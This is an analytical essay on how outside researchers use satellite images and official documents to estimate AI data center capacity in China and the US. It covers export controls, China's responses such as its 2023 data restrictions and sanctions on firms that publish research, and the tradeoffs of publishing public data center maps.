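It is hard to find a bill or committee letter that relies on a map of individual sites. Strider's list would be an obvious one to cite, since it connects data centers to the Chinese military. About 10% of the organizations Strider examined had military, defense-industry or sanctions ties, which Strider and SCSP describe as "many" on the web page promoting the report. The count also combines quite different ties, and a company with a defense contract may have supplied a data center that does no military work.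 A committee could use the list to decide whom to investigate, but not to show what the chips are used for.

Documents can provide more specific evidence. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group, found references to American and Taiwanese technology in government papers on data center projects in Xinjiang. It also found that a subsidiary of China Telecom, a company under US sanctions, runs at least four data centers there and serves agencies designated as military or intelligence bodies. C4ADS uses these findings to argue that the controls don't adequately cover surveillance technology. This is a third position in the dispute, which supports keeping the controls but holds that they let some restricted technology through.

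### Checking an international agreement

The Federation of American Scientists proposes satellite images as one of several methods for checking whether countries keep future agreements on AI. The images could be used to test a government's claims about its buildings, as they were used to test Khazna's announcements about Ajman.

The main objection is that images can't show what a site computes. How much this matters depends on what the countries have promised.

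| Promise | What images could show | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Build no new data centers above 100 MW | Land clearing, halls, cooling equipment | Chips spread over small sites or hidden in other industrial buildings |
| Keep a declared site below a compute limit | A rough range for its IT power | Type and number of chips |
| Shut down a site | Still fans, removed equipment | Chips moved elsewhere |
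| Train no model above a certain size | Almost nothing | The training itself |

Even the promises that satellites can check most easily would need a margin for error. If an agreement set a limit of 100 MW and analysts' estimates were as uncertain as Epoch AI's, their estimate would have to reach about 140 MW before the chance of a false accusation fell to roughly 10%. A country could therefore go well over the limit before anyone had convincing evidence of a violation. Negotiators could allow for this by setting the limit well below the level that worries them.

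Images would be most useful for telling inspectors where to go. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory, which addresses the objection more directly, but someone would still have to check that the chips are where their owner says they are. A satellite image can show that a declared building doesn't exist, or that a supposedly empty one has dozens of fans turning. An inspector could then count the chips, and records stored on them might show how their owner had used them.

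Public monitoring would let countries without spy satellites check both the United States and China. But scrutiny of the two would be unequal, because American sites are better documented and the US government has influence over several of the companies that sell the images. An agreement could reduce the imbalance by requiring each country to declare its large sites, along with their cooling equipment and chip counts. Outside analysts could then check the declared figures, which they do much better than estimating them from images of roofs.

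## How does the watched state respond?

Chinese officials can read the public studies of China's data centers, and some probably do. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, described how China's military and defense industries use web crawlers and AI to extract intelligence from public sources, including foreign research organizations. Such readers would learn from Epoch AI mainly how much foreigners know about the Horinger campus and how they found out, since Huawei already knows what it built there.

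### What a published study gives away

Cottier and Bye named the zones of the Horinger campus, identified the Huawei documents and the public notice they relied on, and posted the whole calculation as a spreadsheet. A Chinese official could work out from this which sites foreigners have studied, which documents revealed those sites, and which parts of a roof analysts look at.

Huawei can also compare the estimate of about 113,000 chips with its own records to learn whether foreign analysts are counting too many or too few, which the analysts don't know themselves. A site's absence from Epoch AI's list is less informative, because an intelligence agency may have found the site anyway.

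Documents are the easiest of these clues to remove. A city can take a completion notice off its website in minutes, but a cooling tower has to stand where it can release heat. A government that wanted less about itself to appear in foreign reports would probably start with documents. China restricted access to many of them in 2023, and there is some evidence that foreign research was one of the reasons.

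### The database restrictions of 2023

Foreign researchers lost access to several kinds of Chinese data within a few months. About 1,600 institutional users outside the mainland lost access to dissertations, conference papers, census data and statistical yearbooks on China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's main academic database. Wind, the largest provider of financial data, hid some companies' owners and ultimate controllers from foreign users. The company-registry services Qichacha and Tianyancha also closed to many users abroad.

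| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published "Silicon Twist", on the Chinese military's access to AI chips |
| July 2022 | China's internet regulator issued final rules requiring security reviews of data exports |
| September 2022 | The rules took effect, and Wind began withholding some data from users abroad |
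| March 2023 | The regulator reportedly told data providers to restrict foreign access further |
| April 2023 | CNKI's restrictions began, and China revised its Anti-Espionage Law |
| May 2023 | The Wall Street Journal reported that American think tank studies had helped prompt the restrictions |

*China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime* (Schneider and Zhang, 2023) quotes at length the Journal's report, whose sources were people who had consulted with Chinese authorities. These sources said the March notice covered company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks. Studies from two American think tanks, CSET and CNAS, had alarmed senior officials. Some officials complained that Washington think tanks were mining Chinese data to justify a hard line, including tighter limits on technology sales.

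"Silicon Twist" is the study closest to the subject of compute. It examines thousands of military purchasing records to find out how the Chinese military obtained American-designed AI chips, then describes how the US government could cut off the supply. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Chinese procurement notices were helping Americans write export controls. The Journal's sources also named CSET's catalog of Chinese programs for recruiting scholars and a CNAS researcher's 2019 testimony to a congressional commission.

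CSET did not confirm that its work had caused the restrictions, and its spokeswoman, Lynne Weil, said it had no insight into what had prompted them, according to Bloomberg. In a statement, CSET called the loss of CNKI access "dismaying" but said it would continue its work. When reporters asked why Wind and other providers had cut off foreign subscribers, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she was not aware of the situation.

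The main rival explanation for the restrictions is the new data rules. *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (Zhu and Xie, Reuters) reports that Wind's salespeople had attributed the restrictions to the internet regulator in 2022, months before the March notice. The blocked data included home and land sales in certain cities, which are of no use to anyone studying military chips. The University of California, Berkeley told its library users that CNKI access would resume once Chinese publishers met the regulator's content-review requirements. The restrictions look more like part of a broad system of data control than a response to a few think tanks.

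The two explanations are compatible. "Silicon Twist" came out only a month before the final data rules, too late to explain why officials had drafted them. But officials still had to decide which data to restrict under those rules, and in March they included procurement documents and patents, which fits the Journal's account well. The Journal described the think tank studies as one motive within a wider campaign to control how the world sees China. That spring, police also questioned foreign consultancies and detained five employees of the American due-diligence firm Mintz.

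Researchers soon found ways around some of the restrictions. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* described people connecting through Chinese internet addresses or buying the missing material from sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Other users could no longer easily check sources such as Qichacha, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had cited in its reports. After April 2023, the service required a Chinese phone number.

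Studies of Chinese compute also continued. Bloomberg's 2025 investigation of the Xinjiang data centers and Strider's list of facilities both relied on Chinese documents, so the restrictions evidently left a lot of material within reach. Nobody can say what these researchers would have found without the restrictions. The loss of ownership records matters most for establishing who controls a building, which satellite images can't show.

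The restrictions may have harmed China as well. Tessa Baker of CSET warned that analysts without data would rely on hearsay and anecdotes and could exaggerate China's technical advances. Schneider, also a CNAS fellow, expected foreign policymakers to assume the worst. Zhang warned that cutting off access worldwide could offend countries friendly or neutral toward China. Another contributor to the same newsletter thought the crackdown might push Washington to improve its open-source collection.

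### Sanctions on companies that publish

China has also punished particular firms. On October 3, 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported what the Canadian firm TechInsights had found when it took apart several Ascend 910C chips. Six days later, China's commerce ministry put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) explains that the listing bars the firm from doing business with anyone in China.

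The ministry (MOFCOM) did not mention the 910C in its published remarks. It accused the newly listed companies of military cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese enterprises, without specifying which accusation applied to which company. The order covered 14 entities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce's addition to Unreliable Entity List including Exelis and TechInsights* (2025), and officials had probably spent more than six days preparing such a list. TechInsights had been exposing Huawei's chip secrets since 2023, so its whole record is a more likely reason for its listing than a single finding.

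In December 2023, China sanctioned the American research firm Kharon, its director of investigations, and Nicole Morgret, an analyst at C4ADS. The foreign ministry called the sanctions retaliation for a yearly US government report on human rights in Xinjiang, according to Fortune (2023). C4ADS still published its findings on data centers in Xinjiang in 2026.

Neither case concerned satellite images of data centers. Similar sanctions would do less damage to an analyst who relies on such images, such as Epoch AI, which needs no Chinese supplier for them. They would hurt SemiAnalysis more, because a travel ban would stop its staff from touring Chinese campuses.

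### The end of Chinese entries in the Top500

Chinese supercomputer operators once volunteered much of the information that analysts now have to look for. The Top500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, relying on owners to submit their machines. China stopped submitting systems in 2022, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

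They attribute the change mainly to American sanctions. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, the United States often sanctioned the organizations behind Chinese supercomputers after the machines were announced. It put the manufacturer Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centers on its Entity List over possible military uses. A Chinese scientist involved in the project blamed "trade frictions" with the United States for the growing reluctance to share information (Chik, *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*).

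After the withdrawal, the Top500 list no longer had official performance figures for China's new machines. The organizers still knew the machines existed, co-founder Jack Dongarra said, because scientists had published papers about using them. China also still had more systems on the list than any other country, since its older machines stayed there.

This case is better evidence of a motive for secrecy than the database restrictions are, because the owners could see what had happened to others who publicized their machines. It also suggests that foreign analysis matters to the owners mainly when a government acts on it. A Chinese company has good reason to fear a report that connects its data center to the military, but little to fear from an estimate of its cooling capacity.

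### Whether Chinese compute has become harder to find

If Chinese owners had become much more secretive, outsiders should be finding a smaller share of the country's compute, but Pilz and colleagues found no such decline. They compared the total 16-bit performance of the Chinese systems in their database, in which Epoch AI hides Chinese names, with a national total from the research firm IDC.

| Year | In the database (EFLOPS) | IDC's total (EFLOPS) | Share covered | Share of that year's growth covered |
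|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% | |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% | 10% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% | 15% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% | 5% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% | 34% |

The share stayed between 10% and 20%, and Pilz and colleagues concluded that greater secrecy had only a limited effect on their coverage. The number of Chinese systems they added per year fell in 2021 and 2022 but had risen again by 2024.

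The last column, which compares the growth of the two totals, is much less steady. The database captured only about 5% of the compute that China added in 2023, then about a third of what it added in 2024. A few large announcements could produce a jump like that. The cumulative share smooths out these swings, so it could easily mask a year or two of real secrecy.

IDC's total is also an estimate, and owners who hide a system from researchers may hide it from IDC too. If China had another 200 EFLOPS in 2024 that neither group knew about, the true coverage would have been 16% instead of 20%, still within the range that looks steady.

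Another difficulty is that Pilz and colleagues built the database for a 2025 paper, so for most systems they measured what someone could still find years later. If web pages about the 2020 systems had disappeared by then, coverage of 2020 would look worse than it was at the time, which could hide a later decline.

Owners can also reveal a system's existence but leave out important details. Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips, or give a performance figure without the number format. The database can still count such a system if its performance is known, so the coverage figure would not fall even though analysts would learn much less about the system.

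The database covered very few of the chips most exposed to American scrutiny. It contained only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China, 3% of ByteDance's reported stock of Nvidia's Hopper chips and none of Tencent's. Pilz and colleagues suggest that Chinese companies may be avoiding American regulators. But the database also held none of Apple's reported chips and only about 5% of Google's, so ordinary secrecy toward competitors could explain much of the gap.

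Foreigners would struggle to count Chinese data centers even if no one tried to hide them. Everlyn and colleagues point out that several of the largest Chinese data center landlords have never listed on a stock exchange and that most of the primary sources are in Chinese.

A better test would follow the same owners for several years and record what each disclosed about every new site. It would also need to extend past February 2025, when the data from Pilz and colleagues end.

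### Warnings from the security ministry

China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, regularly warns the public about satellites, maps and open sources. The warning closest to the work of outside analysts came in mid-2024, when the ministry criticized amateurs who study satellite images of military sites and discuss equipment models and construction progress online. It said their comments could help foreign intelligence agencies (Xu, 2024, *Satellite surveillance*). That October, the ministry said that foreign spy organizations kept using high-resolution satellites to observe China (Zhao, 2024, *China warns foreign spy agencies using satellites to steal secrets*).

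Other warnings have dealt with maps and location data. The ministry was concerned about mapping software that sent data overseas, including secrets about pipelines and military facilities (The Standard, *China Launches Security Probe Into Geographic Data Going Abroad*). In January 2026, authorities asked citizens to report illegal surveying (South China Morning Post, *China warns of covert mapping by foreign forces to steal sensitive geodata*, 2026). Yang's *China warns popular games may provide map data* (2026) describes a June warning about a phone game, apparently Pokémon Go, whose players had scanned real places.

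In another post that month, the ministry warned of "jigsaw-style" collection, in which foreigners assemble scattered public facts into a secret, sometimes under the guise of academic research. This is quite an accurate description of the basic method of open-source intelligence. Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026) gives the ministry's examples, such as estimating a fighter jet's size from objects in the background of a photograph. Epoch AI used a similar method to estimate Horinger from fans, filings and chip sales, but the ministry was writing about weapons at trade shows.

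None of these warnings names AI data centers, and none should be read as a reply to a particular study. Purbrick (2025), in *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness*, describes the ministry's posts as a campaign to teach citizens about security threats and make them suspicious of foreigners. Lingua Sinica, which covers Chinese media, discusses a review of three years of the posts, which found that they treated the most routine daily activities as openings for hostile foreign forces. One post was about spies using wildlife. The ministry posts so many warnings that some were bound to mention satellites soon after a foreign study did.

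The law behind the warnings is also broad. Article 4 of the Anti-Espionage Law, as revised in April 2023, covers stealing, buying or illegally providing state secrets and other "documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests. The law does not define those interests. Victor Shih, who directs a China research center at the University of California, San Diego, told The China Project that even publicly available information could now count as a violation. An official might decide that the law covers a completion filing for an AI building.

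Chinese officials do not appear to have commented publicly on any foreign study of the country's data centers. The nearest comparison comes from Xinjiang, where, according to VOA, a regional spokesperson attacked an Australian think tank for using satellite images to document detention camps and accused it of spreading rumors. Officials may see less need to respond to Epoch AI, whose estimates make Chinese data centers look weak but include no accusation of a crime.

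### Why cities and companies advertise their sites

Local governments and companies want attention for new data centers. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), published in August, promoted Ulanqab's cool climate, wind power and place in the national computing plan, and named the companies coming there. The same state-owned newspaper had published the warning about jigsaw-style collection two months earlier.

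Cities compete for data centers because they bring investment. China's economic planning agency cited estimates that building the national computing network would attract 4 trillion yuan ($593 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030. Guizhou, a poor and heavily indebted province in the southwest, offers cheap land, cool weather and renewable power. TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces* describes villages there welcoming data centers. Mayors can't use a new campus to attract another if they keep it secret, and local officials may also hope that Beijing will notice their success.

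Companies reveal some of their plans because they need to attract customers, investors and staff. DeepSeek had not announced a data center in Ulanqab when it advertised for a senior maintenance engineer there, and analysts took this as a hint that it was building one. Bloomberg then reported plans for 1 gigawatt of capacity. DeepSeek could have left the location out of the advertisement, but fewer suitable engineers would have applied.

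Beijing also benefits from the publicity, because big new campuses support its claim that China can develop AI despite American restrictions. The central government could order cities to stop publishing notices about AI buildings, but it seems not to have done so, perhaps partly because Chinese suppliers and investors would then find its investment program harder to follow.

### Concealment and exaggeration

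The Chinese military has long tried to hide things from satellites. Aftergood (2008), in *China Takes Steps Against Imagery Reconnaissance*, summarized a 2007 American intelligence analysis which found that China was using camouflage and deception and wanted to evade commercial satellites as well as spy satellites. A state might similarly want to hide a data center to protect it from attack, keep a military project secret, or avoid sanctions on the owner.

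Hiding a site of several hundred megawatts would be expensive, because it has to release its heat and draw electricity through large lines and substations. An owner could spread the same computers over many small sites, but matching the 170 MW running at Horinger would take at least 17 sites below the 10 MW at which reliable detection begins. Each would need its own staff and equipment, and the chips would have to exchange data over long distances, which makes large training runs harder. Hiding the computers would also deprive the owner of publicity that attracts customers.

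Hiding what is inside a building is much easier than hiding the building. Owners can choose not to announce the chips or the tenant, and an image won't reveal either. Owners with smuggled chips have a strong reason to keep quiet. *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (Deccan Chronicle, November 2026) carried a report that the Ministry of State Security had set up a working group under the ministry's chief, Chen Yixin, whose work included helping Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. If the report is right, the ministry has its own reasons to discourage foreigners from finding out what Chinese data centers contain.

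Exaggeration costs less than either kind of concealment because a press release is almost free. It can help a company raise money and a city meet its targets. It might even help China as a whole if it convinced foreign governments that export controls had failed. Concern about Huawei's strength was part of the Trump administration's case for allowing H200 sales, though this doesn't show that anyone in China inflated numbers for that purpose. Exaggerated claims could also persuade Washington to tighten the controls instead.

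A company can therefore have reasons both to exaggerate and to conceal. Huawei would like customers to believe that it has plenty of chips, but it would rather not show American investigators where the parts came from. It could overstate its chip supply and say nothing about its suppliers, so an analyst can't correct all of its public statements in the same direction.

A state that tried to look stronger by constructing data centers, rather than just making claims, would have to spend heavily on halls, substations and cooling equipment, and foreigners would still doubt that it had the chips to fill them. China already has many underused halls, so an analyst could easily mistake ordinary overbuilding for a deliberate bluff.

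Inflated claims about data centers, such as the headlines about Envision's campus, are well documented, but nobody seems to have publicly documented a state disguising a large AI data center or building a fake one. That is weak evidence that neither has happened, because a successful disguise would not be in the public record. For sites as large as Horinger, the cost is a better reason to think both are rare.

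## What should analysts keep back, and whom can a public map harm?

Epoch AI used to hide the names of Chinese data centers and now publishes them with satellite pictures. In 2025 its public database of AI supercomputers, built with Pilz and colleagues, listed Chinese systems without names or links and rounded their numbers to one significant figure. Epoch AI kept the full records for China and Hong Kong private. It has since retired that database. The Horinger study of November 2026 gives the campus's name and location and shows close-up images of its roofs.

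### Why Epoch AI hid the names

Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese systems and the titles of the Chinese lists they had used. They explained in an appendix that this was a precaution, because earlier public reports had cited Chinese websites and someone had then redacted some of the pages or replaced them with malware. Readers could write to ask for the method. The malware also put readers at risk, since a researcher who followed a footnote to check a number could infect their computer.

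Rounding protects a source in another way. Chinese announcements often give an exact capacity, such as 24,000 petaFLOPS, which a reader could search for to find the original page. A search for 20,000 would return far too many results. The loss of accuracy is usually small compared with the existing uncertainty. Horinger's 81,000 H100e, for example, would become 80,000. In the worst case, a figure just under 150,000 becomes 100,000, an error of a third.

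Removing the names did much more harm, because it keeps readers from spotting chips that were counted twice. Chinese computing zones sometimes report one total for several data centers, according to Pilz and colleagues, so the same chips can enter a database once under the zone and again under the building. A reader who knows the sites might notice this if the entries were named. An Epoch AI employee checked most of the Chinese entries a second time, which probably caught some mistakes. Outsiders still have to take the Chinese part of the database on trust, including the finding that it covered a steady 10% to 20% of the country's AI computing power.

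### Why it names them now

The replacement database began with only American sites. By July 2026 it had about 60 sites, three of them Chinese, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Neither Epoch AI's methodology nor its entry for Horinger includes a reason for naming Chinese sites. The retired database still carries its notice about protecting sources, so Epoch AI hasn't publicly withdrawn the old argument.

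The change in evidence is the most likely explanation. The old database relied mainly on company disclosures and media reports, while the new one relies on permits and on satellite images, which China can't take down. When Epoch AI launched the new database, it described this shift as a way to verify capacity independently and didn't mention anonymity. It would also make little sense to hide the name of a campus while publishing a recognizable picture of it.

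Epoch AI may also have named the campus because it wanted a concrete example, and an unnamed site would have been a poor one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the institute's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, presented the Horinger study as showing how the imbalance in compute between the United States and China plays out at one site.

But images have not replaced documents. Epoch AI still relies on a local government notice and a reported occupancy rate for parts of its Horinger estimate. These are the kinds of sources Pilz and colleagues feared losing. If such notices stopped appearing, outsiders would struggle to tell whether foreign attention was the cause.

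### What a publisher can hold back

An analyst who has found something can publish all of it, keep parts back, or tell only officials.

| Choice | What it protects | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Nothing | Nothing |
| Delay | Facts that soon go out of date; time to save copies of documents | The chance to check a claim while people are arguing about it |
| Rounding | Sources that an exact figure would lead to | Little, if the estimate is already rough |
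| Withheld sources | Web pages, and the people who posted them | The ability to trace a number or spot double counting |
| Private briefing | The finding and the method | Everything |

Delaying publication protects data centers less than it protects troops, because a campus doesn't move. The most useful delay is probably the few days an analyst needs to save every document before citing it. Copies are best kept in an independent archive, so readers don't have to trust the analyst's own files.

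Withholding sources makes most sense when publishing them could get someone punished. Written guidance for open-source investigators comes largely from human rights work. The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley published in 2020, says investigators should be open about their methods, but also collect no more data than they need and consider the security of people their work might affect. These aims can conflict. Suppose a technician at a Chinese data center posts a photograph of a server label. The photograph could confirm which chips are inside. Publishing it with the account name would let anyone check it, but could also get the technician arrested under China's broad espionage law. An analyst could describe the label, leave out the account name, and show the original to a few other researchers.

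For a completion notice on a city website, a full citation and an archived copy seem better than secrecy. The city published the notice on purpose, and readers can't check the date without seeing it. The risk is mostly that the city may stop publishing such notices.

A private briefing is better than publication when publishing a finding would make it useless. If an analyst learned which warehouse held smuggled chips, publishing the address would give the smugglers time to move them. But if an ordinary estimate of a site's power is shared only in a briefing, outside readers can't correct it. One reader, for example, pointed ChinaTalk to a newer official total.

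Selling the data falls between publishing it and briefing officials. SemiAnalysis keeps its list of Chinese facilities for subscribers, and Epoch AI offers private expert briefings alongside its free data. A paywall keeps out students and most journalists, but it shouldn't count as a security measure, because a state that wanted the list could probably get it through a company with a subscription.

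### What the public maps give away about American sites

The most detailed free maps of AI data centers cover the United States. Epoch AI lists 15 sites in Texas and a handful in all of China. Anyone can download and republish the whole dataset. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* republishes it with a search box and a button that finds the sites nearest to the user.

Entries for American sites are also more detailed, because American permits contain more detail. Permit applications often include blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned, according to Epoch AI. Air-quality permits can add the number and capacity of the backup generators. For one American campus, Epoch AI used a draft air permit with details of the cooling towers. It forecast a fourth building there in January 2028 and a fifth that July, because the land for both was already clear. Epoch AI's viewer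 marks substations, on-site power, backup power and cooling equipment on its images.

Some of this information could help someone who wanted to damage a data center. The location helps little, since companies announce their largest sites and local newspapers write about them. A ranking by size helps more, because an attacker with few weapons could use it to choose targets. The five largest sites in the database have about 28% of its total IT power. The labels on power and cooling equipment may help most, because a site can't run without either and most people wouldn't recognize a substation from above.

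There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has used a public map of AI data centers to plan an attack. Much of the information is available elsewhere. Elon Musk has posted about xAI's Colossus sites, and the developer of the Abilene campus gave its power capacity and number of chips in a company report. A saboteur could find the equipment on Google Earth with some practice. The map would mainly save them time, which would matter more to a small group than to a government.

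As a modest precaution, analysts could leave the substation and generator labels off public pictures of working sites and keep the totals in the spreadsheet. Without the substation labels, readers would find it harder to check a site's power. Removing the labels from cooling equipment would be a worse tradeoff, because it would make the central step of the estimate much harder to check.

Image licenses already limit copying to some extent. Vantor, Airbus and Vexcel own the sharp pictures, and Globaia points out that Epoch AI's open license covers only Epoch AI's own measurements, so Globaia uses free European images instead. These licenses protect the sellers' business but don't keep the sharp pictures secret, because anyone can see them on Epoch AI's website.

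War would strengthen the case for delaying publication, because an attacker could also use a recent image of a damaged data center to decide whether to strike again. Sam Lair thought a two-week delay was enough for images of military targets. That would be a reasonable starting point for data centers too, though it would not stop an attacker with its own satellite or a willing foreign supplier.

### Chinese satellites can photograph the same sites

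China has its own large commercial satellite industry. Its best-known company, Chang Guang Satellite Technology, runs the Jilin-1 network, which had more than 100 satellites by 2024. The network's sharpest images have a resolution of about half a meter, enough to recognize most data center features. A Chinese customer therefore doesn't need Epoch AI or Vantor to see a large campus in Texas.

The United States accuses Chang Guang of helping Iran attack American forces and had earlier sanctioned it for supporting Russian operations in Ukraine, according to *Nvidia Chips Trained AI at Chinese Firm* (The Intellectualist, 2026). The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in *Nvidia çiplerinin İran'ın ABD üslerine saldırılarıyla ilişkilendirilen uydu sisteminde kullanıldığı iddiası*, cites British press coverage of Iranian military documents that describe a September 2024 deal for Iran's Revolutionary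 Guard to pay about $36.6 million to take control of a Jilin-1 satellite. The reported targets were American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan (Shilov, 2026, *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*).

On December 3, 2026, CNBC added that the company had trained an AI model on Nvidia chips to analyze its images. The articles by Anadolu, Shilov and The Intellectualist all draw on this CNBC investigation, so they aren't independent confirmation of it. CNBC had documents about the model's training, but Iran's use of the model in its attacks is still only alleged. The chips came under export controls in 2023, according to Political Wire's *Nvidia Chips Trained Satellite Targeting U.S. Bases* (2026), and the company may have bought them before that.

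Reading satellite images automatically takes little compute compared with training a large language model. The company reportedly used 16 A800 chips, equivalent to about 5 H100s. A computer that small would not show up in a satellite survey of data centers, and no plausible limit on China's total compute would rule it out.

A state may also soon need fewer people to analyze satellite images. *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Chinese aerospace researchers presented a system in which language models break down an image-analysis task, choose the algorithms and recover from errors without human help. One of the researchers said that large-scale practical use was still to come. But if such systems work, a state could label the equipment at every large American data center without hiring many specialists, and a public map would save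 it even less effort than it does now.

### Whether openness is worth the risk

Hiding the public maps would keep little from Beijing, because China can photograph large American sites, read American permits and buy the same industry reports that investors buy. It would keep much more from people in New Albany, Ohio, who can use Epoch AI's map to see how much power Meta's data center in their town draws. Many Americans have a practical reason to look, since a March 2026 Gallup survey cited by AIAIAI.FYI found that 71% of adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, made a similar case to 404 Media, saying that insiders have a lot of proprietary data on AI that many other people lack.

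Officials could get better data on domestic sites without a public map. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments might require companies to report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers. These reports could be confidential and would be far more accurate than estimates based on counting cooling fans. However, the public would learn nothing from confidential reports, and an American reporting rule wouldn't cover the data centers that Chinese companies run in China.

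Public estimates can also calm exaggerated fears. An American official who read only the headlines about Envision's campus might have concluded that China had overtaken the United States. Epoch AI's much lower estimate makes that hard to believe. A secret estimate could have reassured the official, but not the journalists, members of Congress and foreign governments who had read the same headlines.

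The same numbers may have the opposite effect in Beijing. A Chinese official who reads how far Horinger lags behind Colossus 2 could reasonably ask for more money for chips. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and the Chinese government presumably knows it is behind. Still, the argument that shared facts reduce fear is strongest for the country that turns out to be ahead.

The case for publishing a large campus's name, location and estimated range is strong, because the state that owns it knows all three and its rivals can find them out. The case is weaker for a small site that nobody would notice from above. An analyst may be the only outsider who knows what the building is, and publishing could expose the person who revealed it. Analysts should probably decide on such sites one at a time, and keep the source private when in doubt.
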